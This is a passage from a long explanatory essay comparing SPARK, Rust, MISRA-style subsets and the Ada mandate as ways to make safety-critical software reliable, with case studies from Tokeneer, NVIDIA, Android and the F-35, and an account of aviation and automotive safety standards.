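The US National Security Agency (NSA) commissioned the Tokeneer project to measure how much effort this way of working takes. Praxis rebuilt part of a system that controls entry to a secure room by checking a smart card and a fingerprint. *Engineering the Tokeneer Enclave Protection Software* (Barnes, Chapman and colleagues, 2006) reports that three people working part-time spent 260 person-days on it. They wrote 9,939 lines of SPARK for the core and 3,697 lines of ordinary Ada to connect it to simulated equipment.

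| | SPARK core | Supporting Ada |
|---|---|---|
| Lines per person-day while coding | 203 | 182 |
| Lines per person-day overall | 38 | 88 |

SPARK did not slow down the coding itself, but requirements, specification and design took 37% of the project's effort, compared with 29% for coding and proving the core. The team wrote a specification of about 100 pages in Z, a mathematical notation. Barnes (2011), in *Experiences in the Industrial use of Formal Methods*, also counts about 8,000 lines of contracts in the core, or roughly four for every five lines of code.

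The figure of 38 lines a day divides the lines in the core by the effort for the whole project. Leaving out the days spent on supporting software would raise it to about 46. But system testing took only 4% of the effort, compared with a typical 25% on Praxis's other projects, partly because a separate company did much of the testing. If testing had taken 25%, the figure would fall from 38 to about 30. *A Look at Zero-Defect Code* (2008) objects that some of the code is needlessly repetitive, which also inflates the number of lines per day. For example, one log file's name and location appear in 17 places.

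The independent testers simulated a year of use and found no faults in the core's code. Their two relevant complaints were about omissions from the user manual. They concluded with 90% confidence that the software was at least 99.99% reliable under the conditions they tested. The NSA released the whole project to the public in 2008, and by 2011 outside researchers had found five defects in the core, about one for every 2,000 lines. Two were harmless and three could have weakened security. According to Barnes, newer tools would have caught one of the three, proving the remaining security properties would have caught another, and measuring which code the tests had run could have revealed the third.

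AdaCore later repeated the proofs with newer tools. Yannick Moy's *Tokeneer Fully Verified with SPARK 2014* (AdaCore, 2018) describes reducing unproved checks from 234 to 39, which engineers justified by hand. AdaCore also planted four security faults in the code, and the tool detected all of them.

Tokeneer is better evidence than the C-130J because the customer and the independent tester helped write the report, and because outsiders could examine the code. It still does not show what an average team would achieve, because the developers were specialists. Barnes and colleagues warn that many organisations would face a steep learning curve, and they give no figures for a team building the same component by ordinary methods.

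### NVIDIA

NVIDIA tried SPARK at the end of 2018 because its security team wanted stronger evidence than testing could provide. In three months, a small team converted nearly all the code of two security-critical programs from C to SPARK. One was the root of trust for several processors, the component on which the security of their other software depends. This account comes from *NVIDIA*, a 2022 case study by the tool vendor AdaCore, based on interviews with NVIDIA's staff.

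Cameron Buschardt, an NVIDIA engineer, compared new SPARK modules with equivalent modules in C and found no difference in performance. The compiler produced almost identical machine instructions for both. Buschardt's team had proved the relevant properties, so it could leave run-time checks off.

Managers had also worried about delays. James Xu, who led a graphics security group, expected development in SPARK to take twice as long as in C. It did not, and Xu called the effect on schedules "a minor annoyance", as long as teams used SPARK for small, well-isolated components. Developers learned the language quickly, and NVIDIA soon set up its own training. Proving complicated algorithms was harder, and Buschardt's first attempts were disastrous.

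NVIDIA had five trained SPARK developers at the end of the trial and more than fifty by mid-2022. By then many of its products included SPARK components, mostly in firmware, the low-level software built into a device. Fifty people were about 0.2% of its workforce of more than 25,000, although most employees would never write such software.

The company has since extended its use of SPARK to cars. According to AdaCore's *Investing in SPARK*, NVIDIA chose Ada and SPARK for critical parts of DriveOS, its operating system for assisted and autonomous driving, in order to reach the highest level of the road-vehicle standard ISO 26262. The two companies have published their development process so that others can copy it. One part of it, NVIDIA's *Traceability to ISO 26262*, explains that engineers can write both a component's requirements and its code in SPARK, then use GNATprove to prove that the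 code meets the requirements.

The case study shows that a large commercial company found it worthwhile to expand its use of SPARK, but it gives no defect counts from before and after adoption. Its claims about schedules are the impressions of staff who had adopted the method, and the document was meant to sell SPARK.

### Why SPARK stayed in critical components

Barnes wrote in 2011 that industry saw formal methods as suitable only for core functions in especially critical systems, and that the usual objections were cost, unfamiliarity and immaturity. Much of the cost is tied to specifications. A team working at the Gold or Platinum level has to state exactly what its program should do, and Thales found that Gold was easier when clear requirements already existed. If the requirements change often, the team has to keep revising the contracts and proofs. Proofs can also fail after a small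 change to the code or an update to the tools, even when the program is still correct.

Whether this work pays depends on how much testing and fixing faults would otherwise cost. Lockheed could save a great deal because certification testing was so expensive. NVIDIA's firmware is costly to update once customers have the chips, so preventing faults is worth more. A company that tests lightly and can send out a correction the next day has less to gain. NVIDIA's experience also suggests that delays stay small only if teams choose carefully where to use SPARK.

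Existing software is another obstacle. Thales's conversion of 300,000 lines of code took longer than planned because there was so much to rework. The engineers had to replace every feature that SPARK excluded, most notably pointers, which it did not yet allow. Projects also depend on libraries written in other languages, such as those that display a user interface. Altran therefore decides at the start which parts of each system to write in SPARK.

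The market for SPARK's tools and skills is small. NVIDIA's managers asked where they would find engineers and help, since few people in some industries know Ada or SPARK. They valued AdaCore's support, but were reassured that open-source versions would let them continue without it. German recommended SPARK, but advised projects to prefer widely used compilers and languages because more users have had the chance to find faults in them. By that reasoning, SPARK's small number of users is a reason not to adopt it.

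Knowledge of how to use the method also spreads slowly. Dross and colleagues explain that companies usually keep their guidance on formal methods confidential because they see it as a business advantage. AdaCore, Altran and Thales are exceptions. AI systems that can write code and proofs may now reduce the need for scarce specialists.

Even makers of British military aircraft had rarely adopted formal methods by 2003, although their defence standard recommended them. German gives two reasons. Development of some aircraft had begun in the late 1970s, when few suitable tools existed. Later projects had short schedules and bought many ready-made components, for which the civil aviation authorities did not require formal methods.

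## Rust: restrictions enforced by the compiler

Rust requires much less of its programmers than SPARK does. Its compiler checks a few general properties of every program, and the programmer doesn't have to state what the program is meant to do. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, sponsored Rust's early development, and the first stable version came out in 2015.

The main property Rust's compiler enforces is memory safety, which means that a program never reads or writes memory it has no right to use. A single failure of memory safety can let an attacker take control of a machine. *It is time to standardize principles and practices for software memory safety* (Watson, Baldwin and colleagues, 2025) attributes around two-thirds of the critical security flaws in major systems software over two decades to such failures.

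Languages such as Java already provide memory safety, which governments now encourage. But they rely on a garbage collector, which tracks the memory a program still needs as it runs. This takes time and can cause unpredictable pauses, so people who write operating systems and firmware mostly stayed with C and C++. Rust's compiler does most of the memory-safety checking before the program runs.

### A program the compiler rejects

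The C function `fill` shown earlier went wrong when the count of slots left to fill was stored in one of those slots. Here is the same mistake in Rust, without the backup copy of the array.

```rust
fn fill(buf: &mut [usize], left: &mut usize, x: usize) {
    while *left > 0 {
        *left -= 1;
        buf[*left] = x;
    }
}

fn main() {
    let mut slots = vec![3, 7, 7];
    let left = &mut slots[0];
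    fill(&mut slots, left, 3);     // the compiler stops here
}
```

Every value in Rust has exactly one owner. Here the variable `slots` owns an array of three numbers. When `slots` goes out of scope, the program frees the array automatically. Assigning the array to another variable moves ownership to that variable, so the program never frees the same memory twice. SPARK's pointer rules, which are based on Rust's, also move ownership on assignment.

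A program can also borrow a value, which means using it through a reference without taking ownership. Any number of references may read a value at the same time, or one reference may change it, but not both. The symbol `&mut` creates a reference that can change a value. In this program, `left` borrows a slot of the array, and the call to `fill` then tries to borrow the whole array.

A reference's lifetime is the part of the program in which it is still needed. The lifetime of `left` runs from the line that creates it to the call, so it overlaps with the second borrow. The compiler therefore rejects the program with an error that `slots` cannot be borrowed as mutable more than once at a time. Lifetimes also let the compiler reject programs that use memory they have already freed, such as one that frees the array and then uses `left`.

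The compiler accepts this version of `main`:

```rust
fn main() {
    let mut slots = vec![3, 7, 7];
    let mut left = slots[0];       // copies the number 3
    fill(&mut slots, &mut left, 3);
}
```

Now `left` is a separate variable, so writing to the array can't change it and the loop ends after three turns. An analyser for C would have to search every caller of `fill` to rule out an overlap. The Rust compiler checks each call, so inside `fill` the two references are known to be separate.

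The rewrite can still fail. If the first slot held 5, `fill` would try to write to slot 4, which doesn't exist. The compiler doesn't detect this in advance, but it adds a bounds check to the program. If the check fails, the program "panics", which normally means that it stops. Stopping is usually much less dangerous than overwriting other memory.

Rust allows recursion and dynamic memory allocation, both of which Holzmann's rules restrict. The compiler therefore can't determine in general whether a program will end or how much stack it will use. Rust is more expressive than SPARK, but people can establish less about a Rust program.

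### Exceptions in marked blocks

The compiler's check is meant to be a sound analysis, and like other sound analyses it raises false alarms. For example, it doesn't distinguish between slots of an array, so it rejects a program that borrows slots 0 and 1 at the same time to change them, even though the slots don't overlap. Programmers can get around such limits with the keyword `unsafe`. This function, simplified from one in Rust's standard library, divides an array into two parts that a program can change independently.

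```rust
use std::slice::from_raw_parts_mut;

fn split(s: &mut [i32], mid: usize) -> (&mut [i32], &mut [i32]) {
    let n = s.len();
    let p = s.as_mut_ptr();
    assert!(mid <= n);
    // SAFETY: both parts lie inside s, and they do not overlap.
    unsafe {
        (from_raw_parts_mut(p, mid),
         from_raw_parts_mut(p.add(mid), n - mid))
    }
}
```

Here `p` is a raw pointer, a memory address like a pointer in C. The compiler can't confirm that references made from it are valid, so it accepts them only inside an `unsafe` block, where the programmer has to make sure they are valid. The `assert!` line stops the program if `mid` is beyond the end of the array, so no caller can use `split` to reach memory outside it. Other code can call `split` like any ordinary safe function.

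An `unsafe` block resembles a MISRA deviation, and by convention programmers justify it in a comment. Rust requires the programmer to mark the exception, though not to get a manager's approval, so a reviewer can find every `unsafe` block in a project with a text search. Under MISRA C, a programmer can break an undecidable rule without anyone noticing.

*CHERI Myths*, from the CHERIoT project, which builds processors with memory checks in hardware, calls Rust's `unsafe` keyword a big flag in code review. In C, by comparison, any line that involves a pointer may contain a fault, and a reviewer can't rule it out without reading all the code that touches the same memory.

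The `unsafe` flag helps less with code from outside a project. *We Need to Talk About the Actual Guarantees of Rust-based Systems* (Tiffany, Agvanian and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of the 500 most popular Rust packages, which found that more than half called `unsafe` code, not counting calls to the standard library. A caller can't tell from a function's interface whether the function relies on `unsafe` code. CHERIoT describes a tool, Rudra, that found 264 memory-safety faults in public packages. Most reviewers would have missed these faults unless they knew which incorrect pattern to look for.

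### What Rust guarantees

According to Tiffany and colleagues, Rust guarantees only that a valid program never has undefined behaviour. This implies memory safety and the absence of data races. The compiler enforces the guarantee in safe code, meaning code outside `unsafe` blocks, and the programmer is responsible for it inside them. A whole program is therefore memory-safe if all the `unsafe` code it uses, including code in libraries, is correct and the compiler has no relevant bugs.

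Researchers found failures of both kinds in late 2026. *Memory Safety Bugs in Rust Standard Library* (Bae, 2026) describes faults that a Microsoft laboratory found with an AI scanning system. A program written entirely in safe Rust could trigger some of them. The library's `unsafe` code had wrongly relied on other code not panicking, users' code being correct, or the underlying system behaving as expected.

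The compiler had faults too. *What the 11-year-old Rust borrow checker bug means* (Owen, 2026) explains one that let safe code read memory after freeing it. The Rust project noted that a programmer would have to write deliberately hostile code to exploit it. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026), which tested ways of finding faults with AI, reports more. According to *Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler* (Faisal, 2026), the company asked its model Claude to prove safe Rust safe, and Claude instead produced dozens of counterexamples, one only five lines long. Such faults are a small risk to a team of honest programmers, but a larger one to anyone who relies on the compiler to contain untrusted code.

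Tiffany and colleagues found a different problem in systems that rely on guarantees that Rust doesn't make. RedLeaf, an experimental operating system, is designed to recover when one of its parts crashes. Its design assumes that a part with a read-only reference to some data cannot have changed the data. This is usually true in safe code, but the standard library includes types that deliberately allow such changes without breaking memory safety. The researchers wrote a scheduler that used one of these types. If the scheduler crashed at the wrong moment, RedLeaf permanently lost track of a running task. They confirmed similar failures in six other systems, including one that some of the researchers had built.

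Rust also does not guarantee that a program does the right thing. *Kani*, a paper about a verification tool from Amazon Web Services, lists correct results and freedom from panics among the properties the compiler does not check. To prove these properties, a team needs extra tools and specifications, much as in SPARK.

Since version 25.10, the Linux distribution Ubuntu has included a Rust rewrite of GNU coreutils, the basic commands for copying, deleting and listing files. corrode's *Bugs Rust Won't Catch* reviews 44 security flaws that Canonical, Ubuntu's maker, disclosed in the rewrite in April 2026. An outside audit found most of them. In the largest group, a command checked a file's location and then acted on the file in a separate step, which gave an attacker time to substitute another file. The worst flaw let an attacker run code with full control of the computer. In another, a typing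 mistake in the `kill` command could stop every program the user could see.

None of the 44 was a memory-safety flaw. The original C version had at least nine memory faults between 2021 and 2026, mostly reads or writes outside the intended memory. corrode sells Rust training and consulting, but it acknowledges that the audit may have missed some memory faults in the rewrite. It also notes that the GNU tools are 40 years old, so their memory faults have had much longer to be found. It adds that the substituted-file mistake is in some ways easier to avoid in C, because Rust's standard library makes the risky method the most convenient one.

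### Google's Android results

The most detailed measurements come from Android, Google's mobile operating system. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that memory-safety flaws fell below 20% of Android's security flaws for the first time in 2025, down from 76% in 2019 and 24% in 2024. The 2025 figure covers Google's own code and third-party code, in C, C++, Java, Kotlin and Rust.

Google introduced Rust into Android as a direct alternative to C and C++. By 2025, its engineers were adding slightly more Rust than C++, which made it possible to compare the two.

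| Measure | Result for Rust | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Memory-safety flaws per million lines | 0.2 | About 1,000 in C and C++ |
| Rollbacks of medium and large changes | About four times fewer | C++ |
| Time in code review | About 25% less | C++ |
| Revisions before acceptance | About 20% fewer | C++ changes of similar size |

A rollback removes an accepted change that caused unexpected trouble. Rollbacks are disruptive because they can block other teams and lead to investigations. Rust's advantage seems to have grown. A year earlier, Google's *Eliminating Memory Safety Vulnerabilities at the Source*, quoted in Hasnain (2024), had put Rust's rollback rate at less than half that of C++.

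The density of 0.2 comes from one flaw in about five million lines of Rust. Dividing 1,000 by 0.2 gives a ratio of 5,000, which Google describes more cautiously as "more than 1000x".

That flaw, CVE-2025-48530, was in CrabbyAVIF, a library that decodes images. Its `unsafe` code could write past the end of a block of memory. The Hacker News (2025) rates the flaw's severity at 8.1 out of 10 and reports that it could have let an attacker run code remotely. Google fixed it in August 2025, before any public release.

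Android's memory allocator, Scudo, would also have prevented attackers from exploiting the overflow. Scudo surrounds large blocks of memory with areas that the program cannot access, so the overflow caused a crash instead of silently changing other data. The crash helped engineers find the fault, although their crash reports did not make the cause clear. Google still assigned it a vulnerability number, partly because not every Android device uses Scudo.

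### Restricting only new code

Google achieved this without rewriting most of Android. From about 2019, the Android team prioritized memory-safe languages for new development and left old code mostly alone, apart from fixes. Google (2024) explains that this can work because people gradually find and fix the flaws in existing code, so most of the remaining flaws are in new or recently changed code.

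Suppose that the average flaw lasts L years, and that the chance of someone finding it stays the same from year to year. After t years, the fraction of flaws that remain is

e^(−t/L).

With Google's average flaw lifetime of 2.5 years, five-year-old code would keep e^(−2), or about 14%, of its original flaws, so its flaw density would be 7.4 times lower than when it was new. With the longer lifetimes that Alexopoulos and colleagues measured in open-source software in 2022, the density would be 3.4 times lower.

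Google also simulated a growing project that moves its new work to memory-safe languages over ten years. The amount of unsafe code kept growing, but the number of memory-safety flaws fell sharply because the unsafe code was getting older. Android showed a similar pattern. By September 2024 it had recorded 27 memory-safety flaws for the year, and Google projected a full-year total of 36.

Rewriting everything would be far more expensive. Watson and colleagues cite an industry estimate of about $1 trillion per billion lines of code, or $1,000 a line. CHERIoT adds that rewriting takes engineers away from features customers might pay for, and that new code often has faults that years of use had removed from the old code. A company avoids most of these problems by restricting only new code.

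The disadvantage is that old flaws remain dangerous until someone finds and fixes them. An attacker may need only one, so a program that is 99% Rust can still be vulnerable. The formula also describes an average and would change if AI tools found old flaws faster.

### How much of this is due to Rust?

The Rust code in Google's comparison is newer than most of Android's C and C++, so people have had less time to find its flaws. A rough correction uses Google's average flaw lifetime of 2.5 years. If all the Rust code were only one year old, people would have found 1 − e^(−1/2.5), or about a third, of its flaws. Its true flaw density would then be about three times the measured one, which is a small change to a ratio of thousands. The correction assumes that people find flaws as quickly in Rust as in C++, which may not be true.

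A count of one could also be low by chance. A standard 95% confidence interval extends to about 5.6 flaws, or 1.1 per million lines, which would still be roughly 900 times lower than the figure for C and C++. That figure is harder to assess, because Vander Stoep calls it historical and doesn't explain how Google calculated it.

Vander Stoep estimates that 4% of Android's Rust is inside `unsafe` blocks, which would be about 200,000 lines. If those lines were as faulty as C and C++ code, they would contain about 200 memory-safety flaws. Google had found one. Vander Stoep isn't sure why, but points out that most of Rust's safety checks still apply inside an `unsafe` block. It may also help that programmers can check a block's assumptions without studying the whole program, and that these blocks get extra scrutiny.

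The claim about memory safety is therefore strong, especially because the mechanism is clear. The compiler prevents programmers from making most of these mistakes. It's less certain how much Rust contributed to the fall in Android's overall share. New code in Java and Kotlin is memory-safe too, and Google thinks its efforts to make existing unsafe code safer may also have helped. For example, it has added bounds checks to some C++ libraries, as Slashdot's *What Happened After Google Retrofitted Memory Safety Onto Its C++ Codebase?* describes.

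The evidence on rollbacks and reviews is weaker. Google compared changes of similar size and counted only Android's own developers, many of whom write both languages. This reduces the differences between the Rust and C++ engineers, but skilled or enthusiastic programmers may still have chosen Rust first. The tasks may also differ, because a team adding a new component in Rust has little existing code to break, while a C++ programmer may be changing a complicated component that many others depend on. Google could test this by comparing the same engineers on similar tasks in code of similar age, but Vander Stoep does not report such a comparison.

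Google is also reporting on its own decision. It has given the Rust Foundation $1 million to make Rust work better with C++, and Vander Stoep works on Android's security. The report is more credible because he published the near-miss, but outsiders can't check Google's internal data on reviews and rollbacks.

### Evidence after November 2025

A month after Google published its results, a flaw appeared in publicly released Rust code for the Linux version of Binder, the driver that different parts of Android use to communicate. OSV's *CVE-2025-68260* (2025), an entry in a database of open-source flaws, traces it to an `unsafe` operation that two parts of the program could disturb at the same time. If Google counted this flaw, the density would double to 0.4 flaws per million lines, still very low.

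It's FOSS's *The First Rust CVE in Linux Kernel Only Makes Your System Crash* reports that an attacker could not use the flaw to steal data or take over the system, although OSV rates it as high severity. Linux's maintainers announced the flaw alongside more than 150 others in C code. Linux contains far more C than Rust, so this comparison favours Rust less than it seems to.

Counts of published flaws can also make Rust look worse than it is. Kobzol (2026) argues in *How memory safety CVEs differ between Rust and C/C++* that the two communities treat potential memory-safety flaws differently. Rust's maintainers consider a library faulty if safe code could misuse it to corrupt memory, even if no known program does so. Many C functions also corrupt memory if a program calls them incorrectly, but C programmers usually blame the caller.

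Newer Android figures may be hard to compare with older ones. If 36 flaws were 24% of the total in 2024, Android had about 150 security flaws that year. Arghire (2026), in *Android's November 2026 Updates Patch Over 200 Vulnerabilities*, describes a single monthly update that fixed more than 200, though the two counts may not cover the same software. With totals rising so fast, the memory-safety share could fall even if the number of memory-safety flaws rose.

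Google has continued to expand its use of Rust. In April 2026 it announced a Rust component for the Pixel 10's modem, according to BGR's *Your Google Pixel 10 Just Got A Major Security Upgrade*. The component reads internet address data, which an attacker may control.

### What Rust costs

According to Tiffany and colleagues, Rust programs usually run about as fast as C or C++ programs because the compiler checks ownership in advance. Bounds checks still happen as the program runs, unless the compiler can show that they are unnecessary. Programmers can use `unsafe` code to leave out a bounds check, but they must then guarantee that the access is valid themselves, whereas NVIDIA's team could rely on SPARK's proofs.

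Programmers often complain that Rust takes a long time to compile. CHERIoT makes the general point that each extra check takes time to write, maintain and compile, so at some point more checking is not worthwhile. Vander Stoep's comparison has no figures for compile time or running speed, two of the areas where Rust is most likely to do worse.

It also has no direct measure of learning time. Rust's advantage in review time grew considerably between 2023 and 2024, and Vander Stoep suggests this was because the team had become more expert. If so, some of the benefit took years to appear. Google has written its own Rust course and is adding a module on `unsafe` code. Specialised projects also have difficulty hiring. The CHERIoT project expects experienced Rust programmers to become easier to hire, but says that people who also understand, for example, video compression are extremely scarce.

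Rust's best-measured drawback is the difficulty of connecting it safely to older code. Rust's compiler can't check code in C or C++, so every connection relies on `unsafe` code and on assumptions about the other side. *A Study of Undefined Behavior Across Foreign Function Boundaries in Rust Libraries* (2024) found 46 cases of undefined or unwanted behaviour in 37 libraries. Three were in libraries with more than 10,000 downloads a day, and one was in a library that the Rust project maintains. Many of the 46 broke Rust's rules about aliases, which don't apply to C code. Restricting only new code makes this problem more common, because the old and new parts have to work together for years.

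AI may make the old parts easier to replace. Google used it to rewrite giflib, a C library for reading GIF images, in Rust. InfoQ's *Google Rewrites Critical C Dependencies to Rust Using AI and Differential Fuzzing* (2026) reports that the new version ran as fast as the old one, but that people still had to supervise the translation. Niko Matsakis, one of Rust's designers, considers the language a very good fit for AI coding agents in *What agents mean for Rust (and vice versa)* (2026). He has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but an agent can at least correct a rejected program and try again with little effort, whereas a person learning Rust may find the same process slow and frustrating.

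## Mandates, safety standards and liability

Google chose Rust for Android without an order from anyone outside the company. Many other developers have accepted restrictions because a customer, regulator or court gave them a reason to. Outsiders can apply this pressure in four main ways.

| Method | When it takes effect | What a developer risks by ignoring it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer's mandate | Before the contract | Losing the sale | The US Defense Department's Ada rule |
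| Certification standard | Before the product enters service | Being unable to certify it | DO-178C for aircraft |
| Official advice with a deadline | On the stated date | Criticism, and perhaps stricter rules later | US guidance on memory-safe languages |
| Liability | After someone suffers harm | Damages and a loss of reputation | The Toyota acceleration cases |

### The Ada mandate

The US Department of Defense created Ada in the 1970s because its software was expensive and hard to maintain. Between 1968 and 1973 the cost of its computer systems rose 51%, even though hardware was becoming much cheaper. By a widely cited estimate, the department's systems used at least 450 languages and dialects. Few of these had enough users to justify good tools, and often only the original developer could maintain a system. The department wanted one language for all its embedded software, and it released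 Ada in 1980.

The fullest account of the US Defense Department's Ada mandate is the National Research Council's *Ada and Beyond* (1997), which the department commissioned. In 1983 the department required Ada for new mission-critical software. Contractors still often chose other languages, so in 1987 it extended the rule to most of the software it bought or wrote. To use another language, a project needed a waiver, which required showing that a language from an approved list would be more cost-effective over the software's lifetime. Ready-made commercial software was exempt.

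By the mid-1990s the department's weapons systems contained about 50 million lines of Ada, but many projects had ignored the rule. C was never on the approved list, yet in 1994 it made up 22% of the department's mission-critical code in conventional languages, compared with 33% for Ada. Some of that C may have been exempt or older than the rule. But the department had granted only 31 waivers since 1992. Officials had approved most requests, so the committee concluded that most projects that didn't use Ada had never requested a waiver.

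The waiver process discouraged honest requests. Very senior officials decided whether to grant waivers, whereas an engineering director can approve a MISRA deviation within a project. Many managers feared that asking would reflect badly on them, and some used Ada where it was a poor choice. Others rejected good user-interface tools only because the tools did not produce Ada. The rule also treated each system as a whole, which encouraged managers to write all of it in Ada or seek a waiver for all of it. If everyone had complied, the officials would have lacked the expertise to judge all the requests.

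Sometimes programmers were pressed to give up Ada. Robert Dewar (1997), in *Comments on The Decision to End the Ada Mandate*, described a call from the director of a large defence project whose programmers wanted to stay with Ada, although the general in charge insisted on C++. Dewar's company, now AdaCore, sold Ada tools, but he did not want an absolute mandate. He thought a mandate created hostility and gave the impression that Ada was unsuitable for anything else. He wanted the Department of Defense to favour Ada when it awarded contracts.

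### Why Ada did not spread

The department had hoped commercial companies would adopt Ada too, which would have given it cheaper tools and more programmers to hire. But according to one estimate the National Research Council committee cited, Ada accounted for only about 2% of computer applications in the United States.

Poor early compilers were one reason many organisations rejected Ada. The language was hard to compile, and good compilers took several years to appear after 1980. The first compilers were large, slow, unreliable and expensive. C compilers were easier to build and sold in greater numbers, so they were usually available for new processors first, while Ada compilers often came last. By 1996 Ada's compilers were as good as those of its rivals, and one was free. But many organisations had tested and rejected Ada in the mid-1980s and invested in something else, and they were unwilling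 to reconsider it.

Programmers had little reason to learn Ada. A worldwide survey of more than 2,300 colleges with computer science courses found only 285 that taught any Ada, and 6 of the 53 leading US programmes did. In job advertisements in two large newspapers, Ada accounted for less than 3% of the references to languages and tools, while C and C++ each accounted for more than 23%. Defence budgets were also shrinking, so engineers who specialised in Ada risked being unable to find other work.

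The growth of commercial software made these problems worse. By the 1990s a new system usually relied on a ready-made operating system, database and user interface. Vendors supplied these products with bindings for C, the code that lets a C program use them. Ada bindings often arrived months or years later, cost more, and quickly went out of date as the products changed. Switching to the restricted language was difficult and expensive because the rest of the industry had organised itself around other languages, which had little to do with whether Ada programs were easier to analyse.

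### The evidence for Ada's benefits

The committee believed that Ada improved reliability. Most of the comparisons it collected pointed that way.

| Software | Defects in Ada | Defects in other languages |
|---|---|---|
| Compilers and tools at one company | 0.10 | C: 0.68 |
| NASA engineering software | 2.1 | Fortran: 4.8 |
| Embedded weapons systems | 0.30 | C: 0.80; C++: 0.60 |
| Military information systems | 3.0 | C: 6.0; C++: 4.0 |
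| Telecommunications | 0.17 | C: 0.29; C++: 0.14 |

The first four rows show defects per 1,000 lines. The last shows defects per "function point", a measure of how much a program does. In that row, C++ did slightly better than Ada.

The comparison in the first row is the most careful. Stephen Zeigler studied a project with more than a million lines each of C and Ada, and checked whether differences in staff, difficulty or experience could explain the result. Ada needed about 16% more lines than C for the same feature. After correcting for this, C still had 5.9 times as many defects per feature and cost 1.37 times as much. But the programmers were unusually capable and rarely left. Their employer was Verdix, which sold Ada compilers, according to an appendix from the National Academies Press. Verdix had since become part of Rational, one of two Ada vendors with representatives on the committee.

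The National Research Council committee acknowledged that none of the studies favouring Ada had gone through rigorous peer review. It also acknowledged that much of the data was secret, that researchers counted lines and defects in different ways, and that teams whose projects went badly may not have reported their results. Zeigler and NASA's researchers both concluded that other factors, such as design and testing, mattered more than the language. Boeing, which chose Ada without a government mandate, used it for 70% of the new code on its 777 airliner and found no correlation between a system's language and its number of problems.

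The department could have had better evidence about Ada. In 1989 GAO, Congress's audit office, examined 100 Ada projects and found that 87% were still being planned or developed. GAO's *Programming Language* reported that the department had not designed any project to measure Ada's long-term cost-effectiveness, although it had already spent at least $391 million on organisations and projects to support the language. Eight years later the committee still had to rely partly on anecdotes and expert judgement.

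### Fund it or drop it

The committee recommended keeping the mandate only for "warfighting" software, such as weapon control, electronic warfare and battle management. This software had to be highly reliable, and the department could not buy much of it ready-made. The department also already had programmers who knew both Ada and weapons, an advantage that an adversary would find expensive to match. For payroll, logistics and other work that commercial software did well, the committee recommended letting project managers choose the language.

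The National Research Council committee proposed limiting the Ada requirement even for warfighting software. The requirement would cover only parts of a system that were critical or longer than 10,000 lines, and only if no better commercial product or more cost-effective language existed. At least 95% of each such part would have to be in Ada, which left room for small pieces of connecting code. Reviewers would consider the choice of language as part of the project's engineering plan, instead of through separate waivers.

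The defence industry's trade association wanted developers to choose for themselves. The committee objected that the department usually bought one system at a time and looked mainly at its price. A bidder could win with a cheap, fragile system because many officials did not know enough about software to recognise the fragility. The objection is persuasive because even competent developers, choosing well for their own contracts, could leave the department with many incompatible systems to maintain.

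The committee's other condition was funding. The department planned to cut its support for Ada from $10 million a year to almost nothing by the end of 1997, assuming the market would take over. The committee disagreed, because the whole market for Ada tools was worth only about $200 million a year and depended on the department. It advised the department to spend about $15 million a year or drop the requirement. Of the $15 million, $8 million would go to better tools for critical software, and $1 million would finally pay for reliable data on costs and defects.

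This was a small sum compared with the cost of replacing the code it would protect. In one of the committee's data sets, new embedded weapons software in C cost $175 a line. At that price, replacing 50 million lines of Ada would have cost almost $9 billion, enough to fund the proposed support for nearly 600 years. Translating the code might have been cheaper than writing new code, but probably not by enough to change the conclusion.

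### The end of the mandate and the F-35

Emmett Paige, the department's head of computing, accepted much of the committee's advice but rejected its proposal for a narrower mandate. According to the trade journalist John Keller, Paige believed engineers would accept Ada more readily if the department recommended it instead of requiring it. Ralph Crafts, who sold Ada tools, told Keller that removing a rule nobody had enforced would change little. Paige's *Use of the Ada Programming Language* (April 1997) ended both the requirement and the waivers, though project managers still had to consider Ada, along with lifetime costs and risks. Route Fifty's *It's curtains for the Ada Joint Program Office* (1998) reported that the department's Ada office, which had an annual budget of about $4 million, would close that September.

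The F-35 fighter shows what contractors could do with this freedom. *Using C++ on Mission and Safety Critical Platforms* (Emshoff, 2015) describes it as the first major US defence aircraft to use C++. Its software has more than 10 million lines, mostly in C and C++, with some Ada reused from the F-22, according to *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter benefits from modern software testing, quality assurance* in Military & Aerospace Electronics.

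Lockheed Martin, which had used SPARK on the C-130J, allowed its programmers only part of C++. Its *Joint Strike Fighter Air Vehicle C++ Coding Standards* (2005) started from the 1998 edition of MISRA C and added rules for C++ features that C lacks. The company described the result as a safer "subset of a superset". Programmers could use some newer features to avoid dangerous older ones. For example, they had to write small functions as C++ functions instead of macros, which replace text before the compiler checks it.

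The rules have three grades. "Should" rules are advice, and breaking one requires the engineering lead's approval. Breaking a "will" or "shall" rule also requires the product manager's approval. "Shall" rules are the strictest, because someone must verify compliance and programmers must record every exception in the file where it occurs. One "shall" rule limits the number of separate paths through a function, and another allows safety-critical code to use only libraries that meet the highest level of the aviation software standard.

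So programmers of military aircraft still worked under language restrictions after the Ada mandate ended. By using a subset of C++, Lockheed kept access to that language's larger supply of tools and programmers, but got weaker guarantees than SPARK gives.

### Standards that depend on the severity of failure

The Ada mandate applied to both payroll and missile software, but safety standards usually require more where a failure would do more harm. The main standard for civil aircraft software, DO-178C (2011), assigns software to a level according to the worst effect a fault in it could have on the aircraft.

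| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives to meet | What tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, such as a crash | 71 | Every condition, shown to affect the decision on its own |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | Every outcome of every decision |
| C | Major | 62 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | No code coverage requirement |
| E | None | 0 | Nothing |

DO-178C lets developers choose their language, such as C with MISRA's rules, Ada or SPARK. At levels A to C, they must write a coding standard that names the language and any subset of it, and then show that the code follows the standard. A supplement on formal methods also lets them replace some testing with proof, so restrictions can reduce the cost of certification, as Lockheed reported for the C-130J.

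Regulators in the United States and Europe accept DO-178C as a way to show that software is safe enough to fly. A manufacturer can propose another method but must persuade the regulator that it is as good. In practice, almost everyone follows the standard, and a company that doesn't has difficulty selling its aircraft.

ISO 26262, the standard for road vehicles, first appeared in 2011. Engineers score each hazard for severity (S, from 1 to 3), for how often the car is in a situation where the hazard matters (E, from 1 to 4), and for how hard it is for people to avoid harm (C, from 1 to 3). The standard gives the result as a table, but it is equivalent to adding the scores:

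S + E + C = 10 gives level D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, and 7 gives A.

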